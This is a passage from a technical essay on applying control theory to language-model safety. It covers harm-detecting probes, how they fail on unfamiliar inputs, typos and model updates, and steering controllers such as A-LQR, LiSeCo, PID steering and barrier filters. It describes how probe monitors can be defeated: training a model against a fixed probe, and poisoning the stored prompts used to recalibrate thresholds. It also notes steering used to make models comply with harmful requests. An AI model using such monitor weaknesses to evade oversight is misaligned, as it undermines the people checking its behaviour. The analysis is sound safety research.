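| Disguised attacks missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 3.9% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 44.0% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long contexts because it averages the token scores, which dilutes a short harmful request among harmless code. Using only the highest-scoring tokens catches every long attack, but long harmless prompts often contain a few high-scoring tokens too. The probe with the best window compromises between the two, and it misses over 40% of the disguised attacks. So a probe doesn't have a single error rate that an engineer could look up, like the tolerance of a thermometer.

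### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

Probes do much worse on harmful prompts from sources outside their training data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

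To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each question but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became a question about making bread. The probes still classified most of the altered questions as harmful, but most of these errors disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the questions. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. They had apparently learned to detect typical phrasings and trigger words more than harm.

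More varied training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on 29 public datasets and measured the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.998 on familiar datasets, but on datasets left out of training it was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved the AUC on unfamiliar data by up to about four percentage points by appending a short instruction to classify the user's message and reading the activations there. On two of three models, naming the classes "A" and "B" instead of "malicious" and "benign" made almost no difference to the AUC. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, David and Fomin place their detection rate in the range of an earlier study by McKenzie and colleagues, in which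 probes caught 43% of cases on unfamiliar data and the best language-model monitor caught about 55%.

Even typing errors can make a linear probe less reliable. David and colleagues found that a single typo rotates the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, although the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. They made about three small errors in each prompt, mostly near the end, where their linear probe reads the activation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A simple fix, appending a fixed phrase and reading the activation after it, reduced the loss to 0.6 points. Errors spread over half the words are harder to deal with, and they caused a 17-point loss for one of the probes that read the whole message.

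Evidence is mixed on whether measurements of a model's internal state carry over between languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless English prompts and measured how much of it reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The share was under 10% in 11 of 12 pairings of model and language, and 27% for Swahili in Llama. For literal translations, it was negative in half of the pairings. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports strong transfer between English and Chinese for probes that detect whether an agent has read planted instructions. The two results are compatible, because the models have seen far more Chinese than Twi and the Chinese test copied the structure of the English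 one. But a developer can't assume that a probe works in a language without testing it there.

### Changes to the model and attacks

A probe reads the activations of one model, so updating that model can change the probe's error rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 1%, then replaced each model with a later version and left the probes and thresholds unchanged. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. By contrast, when Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false alarms almost stopped, but the probe's detection rate fell from 74% to 37%.

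The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, so a developer who monitored only the AUC would have missed the failures. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones and the AUC stays the same, but many harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold. Eight of the eleven failures came from comparisons between a raw model and a version with chat training. Of eight updates to models that already had chat training, only two caused a failure. Recomputing the threshold on stored harmless prompts fixes the problem without new labels, but attackers can exploit this. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

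Results under direct attack depend on what the attacker can do. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* reports that probes for planted instructions had an AUC of at least 0.956 under attacks designed against them. That is encouraging, but AUC doesn't measure performance at a fixed threshold, and detecting planted instructions is a narrower task than detecting harmful text. Kramár and colleagues found that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

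Training can make a probe stop working even without an attacker. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model against a probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the activations moved across its boundary and the probe stopped working. Probes that the researchers kept refitting could still read the harmful signal, but they rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training because the information was now in a different direction in the activations. A developer who uses a probe in training therefore has to keep refitting it, and a certificate that contains the old probe no longer applies.

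### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a probe detects 99% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. If every flag triggers an intervention, 9,999 of the 10,098 interventions, or about 99%, are needless.

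For half of the interventions to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. The measured changes were increases. At 15.12%, the worst rate Shire and Kim found after an update, the same traffic would produce over 151,000 false alarms for the same 99 catches.

The harm from false alarms depends on the intervention. Blocking 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 99 harmful ones may be unacceptable, but slightly changing the tone of the responses might do little damage. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which raises the threshold and lets more attacks through. A second check can ease this trade-off. They also tested a cascade that relies on the probe when its score is clearly high or low and passes the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to a language model.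 The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

A controller that reads a probe at every token has many more chances to raise a false alarm than one that reads it once per prompt. If each token had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply of 500 tokens would trigger at least one intervention 99.3% of the time. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but an error rate measured per prompt can't simply be reused per token.

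### The bound that a proof needs

A measurement-robust barrier function keeps a system safe with an imperfect sensor by requiring the controller to choose an input that satisfies the barrier condition for every state that could have produced the current reading. For the tank with γ = 0.5, a reading of 0.9 and a sensor error of at most 0.1 mean that the true deviation lies between 0.8 and 1. The inputs that are safe for all of these values run from −1.86 to −0.2, whereas with an exact sensor the range would be −2.03 to −0.13. The range shrinks as the error bound e grows. Once e exceeds 0.71, a reading of 0 leaves no permitted input, because no input is safe for deviations of both e and −e.

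The method works well for a robot whose camera locates an object to within a few centimetres. It requires a number e that the error of a reading never exceeds, and no such bound is known for any probe on a language model. One obstacle is that the only reference for a harmfulness score is human judgement, whereas an engineer can check a thermometer against a better one. People disagree about many texts, and a steered activation may not correspond to any prompt they could judge.

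Measured error rates are also averages over a test set. A miss rate of 1% does not measure how far off the probe's scores are on the texts it misses. If the probe gives one clearly harmful text the score of a typical harmless one, then e is at least the difference between that score and the correct one. Every study above found misses, and an attacker can search for the worst of them. A bound that covered them all could easily be so large that no input would satisfy the barrier condition.

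Statistical methods can provide a weaker bound. They can limit the rate of false alarms with high probability if the prompts used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as those in deployment. Shire and Kim point out that scores from before an update may not satisfy this assumption. An attacker who chooses unusual prompts also violates it. Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies to the average prompt, not the worst one.

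Steering creates another difficulty similar to Doyle's. The proof for the tank assumes that the sensor error stays bounded whatever the controller does. But a steering controller changes the same activations that the probe reads, typically in the direction that lowers the probe's harm score. A low score after steering may mean that the model has become less likely to write something harmful, or only that the controller has changed the probe's reading. To tell which, a developer has to judge the text that the model then writes, or use a second sensor that the controller doesn't influence.

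Some researchers are trying to get more out of activations than a single score. Anthropic, for example, has trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. These translations can reveal things that nobody thought to train a probe for. But a learned system produces them, so a proof that relied on them would need a bound on their error.

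## Modelling the dynamics and bounding the model's error

Even a perfect sensor shows only a system's current state. An engineer also needs a model of the dynamics to choose an input or prove anything about its effect, and every model is somewhat wrong. Proofs in robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with this error, cover every system within a stated distance of the model.

With the feedback rule u = −0.7x, the tank remains stable if its true growth factor is 1.2 + d for any constant d between −1.5 and 0.5. Changing the gain shifts this range but keeps its width at 2. With u = −1.2x, for example, d can be anywhere between −1 and 1.

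The range also depends on the form of the error. If the error acts through the previous deviation, so that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + d·x(t−1), then d has to lie between −1 and 0.5. With longer delays, the lower limit approaches −0.5. An engineer who knows only the size of the error has to allow for its worst form. Suppose the error never adds more than δ times the largest deviation so far. The next deviation is then at most 0.5 + δ times that largest deviation, so the tank stays safe whenever δ is below 0.5, even if the error is nonlinear or changes over time. This is called a small-gain condition. Such conditions require little information about the error beyond a bound on its size, but that bound has to cover everything the model leaves out.

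### Spillover

A large satellite with flexible panels can vibrate in many patterns, or modes, and engineers usually model only a few of them. *Robust Control of Flexible Structures* (Gary Balas, 1990) states that such structures are so large and complex that tests of them produce models too inaccurate for control. The controller can then interact with the modes missing from its model. *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis* (Mark Balas, 1981), a study of a proposed solar power satellite, calls it control spillover when the actuators excite the ignored modes and observation spillover when those modes contaminate the sensor readings.

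Both effects appear in the tank if it has a second mode x₂ that the engineer has ignored. On its own this mode is harmless, because it shrinks by 5% per step. But the heater also drives it with weight 0.5, and the sensor also picks it up with weight 0.5:

x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.95x₂(t) + 0.5u(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t)

The engineer, who knows only the first equation and takes y for x₁, applies u = −0.7y and expects the deviation to halve at every step. Substituting this rule into the true system gives

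x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) − 0.35x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = −0.35x₁(t) + 0.775x₂(t).

The eigenvalues of this system, the factors by which its two basic patterns grow or shrink per step, are about 0.26 and 1.01. The second is greater than 1, so the full closed loop slowly diverges. From x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first mode falls to 0.34 within four steps, but then grows by about 1.4% per step. It leaves the safe set at the 86th step, so a test of 50 steps would have found no violation.

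In the growing pattern, x₂ has the opposite sign to x₁ and is about one and a half times as large, so it cancels most of x₁ in the sensor reading. The reading is 27% of x₁, and the controller responds with an input of 0.19|x₁|, slightly less than the 0.2|x₁| needed to hold x₁ constant.

If either coupling were absent, the eigenvalues would be 0.5 and 0.95 and the system would be stable. With both present, changing the gain does not help, because u = −ky leaves one eigenvalue above 1 for every k. A controller that estimates both modes can stabilise the system, but only an engineer who knows about the second mode would build one.

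A bound on the ignored mode would have revealed the problem. A constant input of 1 eventually drives x₂ to 10, which adds 5 to the reading, but this design tolerates at most about 3.6. With a coefficient of 0.92 instead of 0.95, the ignored mode would add about 3.1 and the loop would be stable. *Robust Control of Flexible Spacecraft* uses similar measures to compare several controllers on a realistic spacecraft.

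The linear-quadratic regulator doesn't prevent spillover. According to *Spillover stabilization in the control of large flexible space structures* (1988), engineers usually designed such regulators, together with Kalman filters, for only the few modes they wanted to control, and the resulting controller could destabilise the other modes.

### Controllers that learn the model

A fixed gain covers growth factors in a range no wider than 2. Adaptive controllers adjust their gains while they run, with the aim of covering a wider range. In the late 1970s several researchers proved that such controllers were stable from any starting condition. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that the proofs shared a restrictive assumption, that the designer knows the system's relative degree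 (roughly the number of integrations between its input and its output). Real systems always have some unmodelled fast dynamics, so nobody knows this number exactly.

The example is a system that the designer believes to be first-order but that also has two fast, heavily damped modes. In the designer's model, the system is stable at any positive feedback gain. A standard stability test on the full system puts the upper limit on the gain at about 17. The adaptive controller started with a gain of 0.65, which seems well below that limit.

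The trouble comes from the rule that adjusts the gain, which multiplies the measured output by the tracking error and adds up the result over time. A disturbance in the sensor appears in both factors, so their product contains the square of the disturbance, which doesn't average out to zero, and the gain drifts. In one simulation with a constant target and a small oscillating disturbance, the output seemed to settle while the gain kept drifting, until the system became unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time.

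Some target signals caused instability without any disturbance. A target oscillating at 16.1 radians per second made the system unstable within 20 seconds. At that frequency, the unmodelled modes turn corrective feedback into reinforcement. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did not cause instability. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practice.

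In a reply printed directly after the paper, Karl Johan Åström, one of the founders of adaptive control, agreed that the failures were real but explained them differently. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the two could drift along a curve of equally good fits. A target that varies enough, at low enough frequencies, determines both. If the target doesn't vary enough, the designer can add small perturbations or switch the adaptation off. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives a matching theorem that all signals stay bounded if this variation is large compared with the disturbance. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that variation helps, but warned that even with it the controller may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

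A later fix limits the gain itself. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that an adaptive controller with such a limit keeps all signals bounded for any bounded target, and their theorem covers the example of Rohrs and colleagues. However, the unmodelled dynamics must belong to a class for which the system would remain stable with the gain held at its limit, so the designer needs to know something about the dynamics that the model omits.

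*Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control, and discusses it alongside other failures that have known explanations and remedies. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) claims only that the remedies enlarge the set of situations a controller can handle. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares unmodelled dynamics to the unseen data that a trained model encounters in use, and notes that guarantees are usually no longer global once the analysis includes unmodelled dynamics.

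### A linear model for each layer

The exact dynamics of a language model are available to its developer, who has all the weights. But the equations are too complicated for most proofs, so researchers replace them with simpler ones and have to account for the difference.

One simplification treats a model's layers as small time steps of a differential equation. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues explain when this is accurate for residual networks, in which each layer adds an update to its input. Under some technical conditions, the equation approximates the network to within any chosen error tolerance if the network has enough layers and each makes a small enough change. But a trained model has a fixed number of layers and fixed weights, so a developer can't reduce the error this way.

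Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, keep the layers as separate steps and approximate each one by a linear map. Their method, A-LQR, applies the linear-quadratic regulator to steering. The state z_k is the activation of the last token at layer k, and the controller adds a steering vector u_k:

z_{k+1} = φ_k(z_k) + u_k,

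where φ_k is the layer's ordinary computation.

The usual steering vector for reducing toxicity at layer k is the average activation on benign prompts minus the average on toxic ones. It has length μ_k and direction v_k. The feature strength of an activation z_k is its component along v_k, v_kᵀz_k. The target strength is β*_k = λμ_k, where the designer chooses λ. A larger λ pushes the activations further in the benign direction.

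They then linearise each layer around the benign average z̄_k. The Jacobian A_k is the matrix of the layer's partial derivatives at that point, and it describes how a small change in the layer's input changes its output. If δz_k is the deviation from z̄_k, then

δz_{k+1} ≈ A_kδz_k + u_k.

The regulator minimises a sum of penalties over all layers, with a matrix Q_k that weights the squared deviation and a matrix R_k that weights the squared steering. It works backwards from the last layer. Let S_k be the matrix that gives the lowest possible cost from layer k onwards. At the last layer it is just the final penalty, and the earlier ones follow from the Riccati recursion:

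K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)⁻¹S_{k+1}A_k

S_k = Q_k + A_kᵀ[S_{k+1} − S_{k+1}(S_{k+1} + R_k)⁻¹S_{k+1}]A_k.

With every penalty equal to 1, the tank's last three gains are 0.79, 0.76 and 0.6, in that order. Earlier gains are larger because an early correction also lowers the total penalty over all the later steps. In a language model, each layer has its own A_k, so the gains also depend on how later layers will amplify or shrink a change. Most steering methods don't account for this because they treat each layer separately.

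The controller then applies

u_k = (β*_k − v_kᵀz_k)K_kv_k.

The number in brackets is the measured shortfall in feature strength, and K_kv_k is the direction in which to push. Jacobians take a lot of compute to calculate, so Skifstad and colleagues calculate the gains once and reuse them for every prompt and token (for Llama-3-8B the stored gains take about 2 gigabytes). The controller still reacts to the activation it measures at each layer.

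### The tracking-error theorem

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the activations can stray from the reference:

‖δz_k‖ ≤ ‖Φ_{k,1}‖‖δz_1‖ + Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} ‖Φ_{k,i+1}‖(‖ε_i‖ + ½L_i‖δz_i‖²).

- Φ_{k,j} is the product of the closed-loop matrices A_i − K_i from layer j to layer k − 1. Its size limits how much of a deviation at layer j survives to layer k.
- The term with δz_1 is what remains of the deviation at the first layer.
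- ε_i is the error in the reference itself. The benign averages are not a run of the model, because putting an average activation through a layer does not give the average of the layer's outputs.
- L_i measures the layer's curvature. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance from the point of linearisation, and ½L_i‖δz_i‖² has to be at least as large as that error.

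The proof expresses the exact deviation at each layer as the linear prediction plus these two errors, then tracks how each error propagates through the remaining layers. If the closed-loop matrices shrink deviations strongly enough, earlier errors decay faster than new ones accumulate.

A version with one variable shows why the guarantee is local. Let the closed loop halve a deviation, let the reference error be 0.05 and let L be 0.4. The bound b then changes from layer to layer by

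b_{k+1} = 0.5b_k + 0.05 + 0.2b_k².

If the bound starts at 1, it falls to 0.75, then 0.54, and approaches 0.10. If it starts at 3, it rises to 3.35, then 3.97, and keeps growing. For starting values above about 2.4, the theorem is still true, but its bound soon becomes too large to be useful.

A corollary turns this into a bound on the error in feature strength, assuming that the reference already has the target strength at every layer. The benign average generally doesn't, because the designer can set λ to any value, and the difference between its strength and the target then adds to the error.

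The controller in the theorem also differs from the one in the toxicity experiments. The theorem assumes the input −K_kδz_k, which responds to the whole deviation, but the formula for u_k above responds only to the component along v_k, one direction among thousands. With this second controller, the closed-loop matrix is A_k − K_kv_kv_kᵀ, so the products in the theorem would need recalculating and might not shrink.

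This makes spillover possible. The controller doesn't measure the other directions, but its input K_kv_k can excite them, and later layers can mix them back into the measured one. A few dozen layers are too few for the slow divergence seen in the tank, but the final error could still be large if a few layers strongly amplify the unmeasured directions.

### Where the constants come from

The bound depends on the values of L_i, which Skifstad and colleagues estimate from samples. They run the model on random prompts while a regulator tracks a reference trajectory, measure the error of the linear approximation at each layer, calculate the L_i that would exactly account for it, and take the largest value seen. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the resulting bound held at every layer in ten runs.

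A maximum over samples can't exceed the true maximum and may be well below it. If ten runs supply the maximum for a layer, an eleventh run drawn in the same way has a one-in-eleven chance of exceeding it. That figure doesn't apply to an attacker's prompt, which doesn't come from the same distribution. The inequality holds by algebra for the runs used to set the constants, so only new runs test it. Skifstad and colleagues note that existing statistical methods could turn the samples into an upper bound that probably holds. A proven bound would require bounding the layer's curvature over a whole region of activations, which is related to finding Lipschitz bounds for whole models.

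They also tested prompts unlike those used to make the reference, such as Japanese text steered towards a reference made from computer code, and adversarial prompts. The linear approximation got worse and the bound became looser, but the measured tracking remained stable. The stable tracking is encouraging for the controller, but the guarantee was weakest on the prompts where a developer would most want it.

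Reusing the gains depends on a separate finding that a layer's Jacobians are similar across prompts. Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared them in pairs. Their score compares the output directions that each matrix amplifies most, and is 1 when these match. For unrelated prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in between. For prompts about a single topic, it was more consistent across layers and was about 0.5 in the middle layers. They found similar patterns in Qwen and Llama models.

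These scores show that the layers have a common structure, which helps explain why fixed gains work. But a robustness proof would need a bound on the size of the difference between the Jacobians, and a controller that tolerates a difference of that size. The scores don't provide this bound because they ignore overall scale and which inputs produce the amplified outputs. A matrix compared with its double scores 1. In one dimension, any two non-zero numbers score 1, including growth factors of 1.2 and 1.8, even though the tank's controller works for 1.2 and fails for 1.8.

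Part of that difference comes from attention to earlier tokens, which makes the function φ_k of the last token's activation change with the prompt. The theorem allows any gains and can be applied to each prompt separately, but A_k, ε_i and L_i then differ between prompts. A guarantee for all prompts must use their worst values.

### From one pass to a whole reply

The theorem covers one pass through the layers, which produces one token. For simplicity, Skifstad and colleagues leave token-by-token generation out of the planning model and apply the same controller again at every pass. A reply of 100 tokens therefore has 100 separate bounds, each starting from a new deviation δz_1 and a new context. The theorem does not limit how the context changes between tokens, so a model could keep its feature strength near the target at every token while the conversation moves into contexts that the benign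 and toxic prompts did not cover.

One proposed extension of the method treats the random choice of tokens as a disturbance. Control theory handles small disturbances well, but the effect of a different token can be large. A useful theorem would need to show that these effects are bounded and that the controller can recover from them.

### What the experiments show

The method works well in practice. Skifstad and colleagues gave each model 1,000 prompts from a standard collection in each of five trials, let it write up to 100 tokens, and counted the continuations that an automated classifier labelled toxic. They also tested S-PID, a controller that tracks the same target without modelling the layers, by responding to the error, its running sum and its latest change. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a large increase suggests less natural writing.

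| Model | Toxic, unsteered | Toxic, S-PID | Toxic, A-LQR | Perplexity, unsteered | Perplexity, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 | 12.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 | 8.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 | 8.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64% | 2.32% | 1.12% | 7.65 | 7.89 |

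Llama-3-8B's toxic continuations fell from about 257 in 5,000 to about 6. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed about the same. On a second collection of toxic comments, its toxicity rate also fell, from 7.18% to 0.24%.

S-PID's results show that feedback achieves much of this without a model of the dynamics. On a set of highly toxic prompts, S-PID was more effective than A-LQR at moderate targets. With λ = 1, it reduced Llama-3-8B's toxicity rate from 39.7% to 2.7%, compared with 13.2% for A-LQR. At λ = 2, however, S-PID's text became incoherent on most models, whereas A-LQR reached 1.3% on Llama-3-8B at λ = 2.5 with only moderately less varied wording. The linear model seems to matter most when the controller has to steer strongly. But low toxicity alone is weak evidence that the linear model is accurate, since S-PID also achieves it without one.

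The controller tracks feature strength, but how feature strength affects behaviour has to be measured by experiment. Skifstad and colleagues steered Llama-3-8B towards football and church at the same time, with the same λ for both. At λ = 0.5, 14% of the texts involved football and 2% involved church. At λ = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%. The same target had quite different effects on the two topics, and we couldn't derive any of these percentages from a theorem that feature strength stays close to its target.

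Steering along one direction can also unintentionally change other abilities. Steering Qwen-2.5-32B to answer misleading questions truthfully raised its combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7, but lowered its MMLU score from 82.8% to 75.4%. A bound on the tracked feature does not rule this out, because the tracking error does not include the loss of general knowledge.

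### How much error feedback absorbs

Skifstad and colleagues argue that the linear model doesn't have to be exact, because the controller measures the real activation at every layer. If the approximation is wrong at layer 10, the error shows up in the measurement at layer 11 and the controller corrects for it. The same idea appears in the theorem as products of closed-loop matrices, and the stable tracking on unfamiliar prompts supports it. Feedback also lets engineers fly aircraft with imperfect models.

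The argument works for errors that the sensor can detect and that stay within the controller's margin. In the spillover example, feedback ran at every step and the sensor reading fell to 9% of its initial value within five steps, but the system was already diverging. A-LQR measures one direction and leaves thousands unmeasured, so tracking errors can be small along that direction while errors elsewhere are large. To rule out those large errors, a developer would need to bound how strongly the layers couple the unmeasured directions to the measured one in every context that a conversation can reach.

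## Designing the controller and running it on every token

Feedback can correct modelling errors only if the controller chooses suitable inputs and delivers them in time. Delay is less of a threat to stability in a language model than in the tank. The tank keeps heating while its controller calculates, so a correction that arrived two steps late made the temperature swing more and more widely. A language model does nothing between tokens, so the server can hold back the next step until the correction is ready. A slow controller therefore makes replies slow and expensive but doesn't make the system unstable.

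Choosing the inputs is harder. Researchers have built several controllers for language models, and the theorems that come with them cover very different things.

### Correcting a probe's score at every layer

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, describe one of the simplest controllers with a guarantee. The name is short for linear semantic control. At each layer, a linear probe multiplies the activation x by a weight vector W and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the text is toxic. If the score is at most a chosen limit p, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector that brings the score down to p:

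θ = (ln(p/(1 − p)) − Wᵀx) W / ‖W‖².

If W = (3, 4), x = (1, 0.5) and p = 0.5, then Wᵀx is 5 and the score is 0.993. The formula gives θ = (−0.6, −0.8), which moves x to (0.4, −0.3), where Wᵀx is 0 and the score is exactly 0.5.

This guarantee needs no model of the dynamics, because the controller edits each layer's output before it reaches the next layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso started with the harder problem of finding the smallest total edit across all layers, which requires predicting how each layer responds. Solving each layer separately no longer guarantees the smallest total edit, but it still keeps every score within its limit.

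The guarantee covers only the score, and it would hold even for a probe with random weights. For it to apply to the text, the probe would have to be correct at every activation the model can reach. Cheng and Amo Alonso say that such assumptions rarely hold in practice. In their experiments on three models with two to eight billion parameters, the controlled scores fell within the requested range, but some of the text was still toxic or negative even at extreme settings.

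The gap was clearest when they steered English prompts towards Spanish. A language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's continuations an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish on familiar kinds of prompt, but only 0.29 on prompts of computer code. With unfamiliar prompts, Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese, even though the algebra guarantees the probe scores in those runs too. The probes had only learned to tell English from Spanish, so they may well have counted French as Spanish.

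### PID steering and the open loop

The tank's controller is proportional, meaning that its input is a fixed multiple of the current deviation. Such a controller can't fully cancel a constant disturbance. Suppose sunlight adds 0.1 to the deviation at every step. With u = −0.7x, the next deviation is 0.5x + 0.1, so the deviation settles at 0.2 instead of 0. Engineers call this remaining deviation the steady-state error. It persists because the controller cools only while there is a deviation, so some deviation must remain to offset the sunlight. A gain of k leaves an error of 0.1/(k − 0.2), and since the loop is stable only for k below 2.2, the error can't get below 0.05.

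The usual remedy is an integral term, which responds to the sum of past deviations. If the tank's controller also subtracts 0.1 times that sum, the deviation peaks at about 0.17, drops slightly below zero at the 13th step, and then settles at zero. The accumulated sum now supplies the constant cooling. A derivative term, which responds to the latest change, can reduce the overshoot. A controller with proportional, integral and derivative terms is called a PID controller.

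*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* applies this to the layers of a language model. The error r(k) is the average activation at layer k on prompts with the desired property minus the average on prompts without it. The steering vector is

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k − 1)),

where the sum runs over the earlier layers. Several popular steering methods turn out to use only the first term. To analyse them, the paper shows that the average error follows

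ē(k+1) = Ā(k)(ē(k) − u(k)) + w(k),

where Ā(k) is the average Jacobian of the layer and w(k) is a disturbance that comes from differences between prompts. If the disturbance settles at a constant value, proportional steering leaves an error proportional to it. The integral term removes the part of the disturbance that steering can reach, provided the gains and Jacobians are small enough for stability.

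These theorems concern the average error over training prompts, which can be zero even when individual prompts have errors, such as 1 and −1. Steady-state error also describes long-run behaviour, and the paper's longest example of it runs through a randomly initialised network of 150 layers, which is deeper than most real models.

A more basic objection is that the usual additive version of the controller is open-loop during deployment. The developer uses feedback only while designing the steering vectors, which are computed from averages before deployment. Every prompt then gets the same vector at a given layer, whatever the current activations are. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raises this objection against constant interventions in models that control robots. Such interventions often spoil the robot's task because their strength doesn't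 adapt to the robot's surroundings. The proposed alternative measures a quantity such as height at every step and adjusts the steering to the remaining error. A-LQR, the controller of Skifstad and colleagues, also responds to the activation it measures.

Without feedback, small errors grow in an unstable system. Suppose an engineer records the inputs that bring the tank from 0.5 to 0 and replays them on a tank that starts at 0.6. The extra 0.1 grows by a fifth at every step, and the tank leaves its safe set at the 13th. A few dozen layers may not amplify errors this way, and open-loop steering can work well on average. On Llama-3-8B, PID steering reduced toxic continuations from 5.8% to 0.7%. The corresponding proportional method reduced them to 1.2%, but the gap between the two methods is about as large as the spread between runs. The paper also used PID steering to make models comply with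 harmful requests, with success rates of up to 95%.

### Filtering tokens and looking ahead

A controller can also act on the text directly. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) describes a 2024 method by Miyaoka and Inoue that uses a barrier function to constrain next-token probabilities. The simplest filter of this kind allows a token only if h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), where h is a text classifier's safety score, x is the text so far, and x′ is that text with the token added. If the text so far scores 0.4 and γ is 0.5, the filter removes every token that would take the score below 0.2.

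Here the dynamics are known exactly, because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. As long as some token passes the test, the score can't become negative. But the classifier has to evaluate unfinished sentences, and the filter can reach a point where no token passes. The filter may also be slow, since checking 50 candidates at each of 500 tokens takes 25,000 classifier runs. Tran and colleagues note that barrier filters based on text classifiers can add substantial overhead.

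The barrier condition also allows the score to fall from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on, which leaves less and less room for errors in the model. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) address this with a filter that keeps a minimum distance from the toxicity threshold. They prove that, under stated conditions on the transformer and the classifier, the state never violates this margin if it starts far enough inside. They also derive a computable limit on the disturbances that the guarantee can tolerate, which most other work on language models lacks. Their proof treats the transformer as a continuous-time system, but a real model computes in separate layers, so the limit would also have to cover that difference.

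Karnik and Bansal's method tries to predict offensive text several tokens ahead. It adapts reachability analysis, but computing values on a grid is impossible with thousands of variables, so they train a neural network instead. Let ℓ be 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on tweets. The value of an activation is the lowest ℓ that the rest of the reply will reach under greedy decoding, so a value of zero or less predicts an offensive reply. The network learns these values backwards, since the value at one token is the smaller of the current ℓ and the value at the next token.

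In classical reachability, the value function assumes the best available control, so a positive value proves that some control can keep the system safe. Karnik and Bansal instead compute the value for the unsteered model, so it predicts only what will happen without intervention. When the value falls below a threshold, their controller tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. They have no bound on the prediction error at these altered activations, and even the best change tried may have a negative value.

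On Llama-2-7B, the network caught 98% of unsafe completions but also flagged 25% of safe ones. Across five models, steering made between 54% and 85% of the otherwise unsafe replies inoffensive, though some of these replies were rather strange. For example, a steered model imagined being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm" in response to a prompt that had led to a disturbing story about a child without steering.

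### How BarrierSteer works

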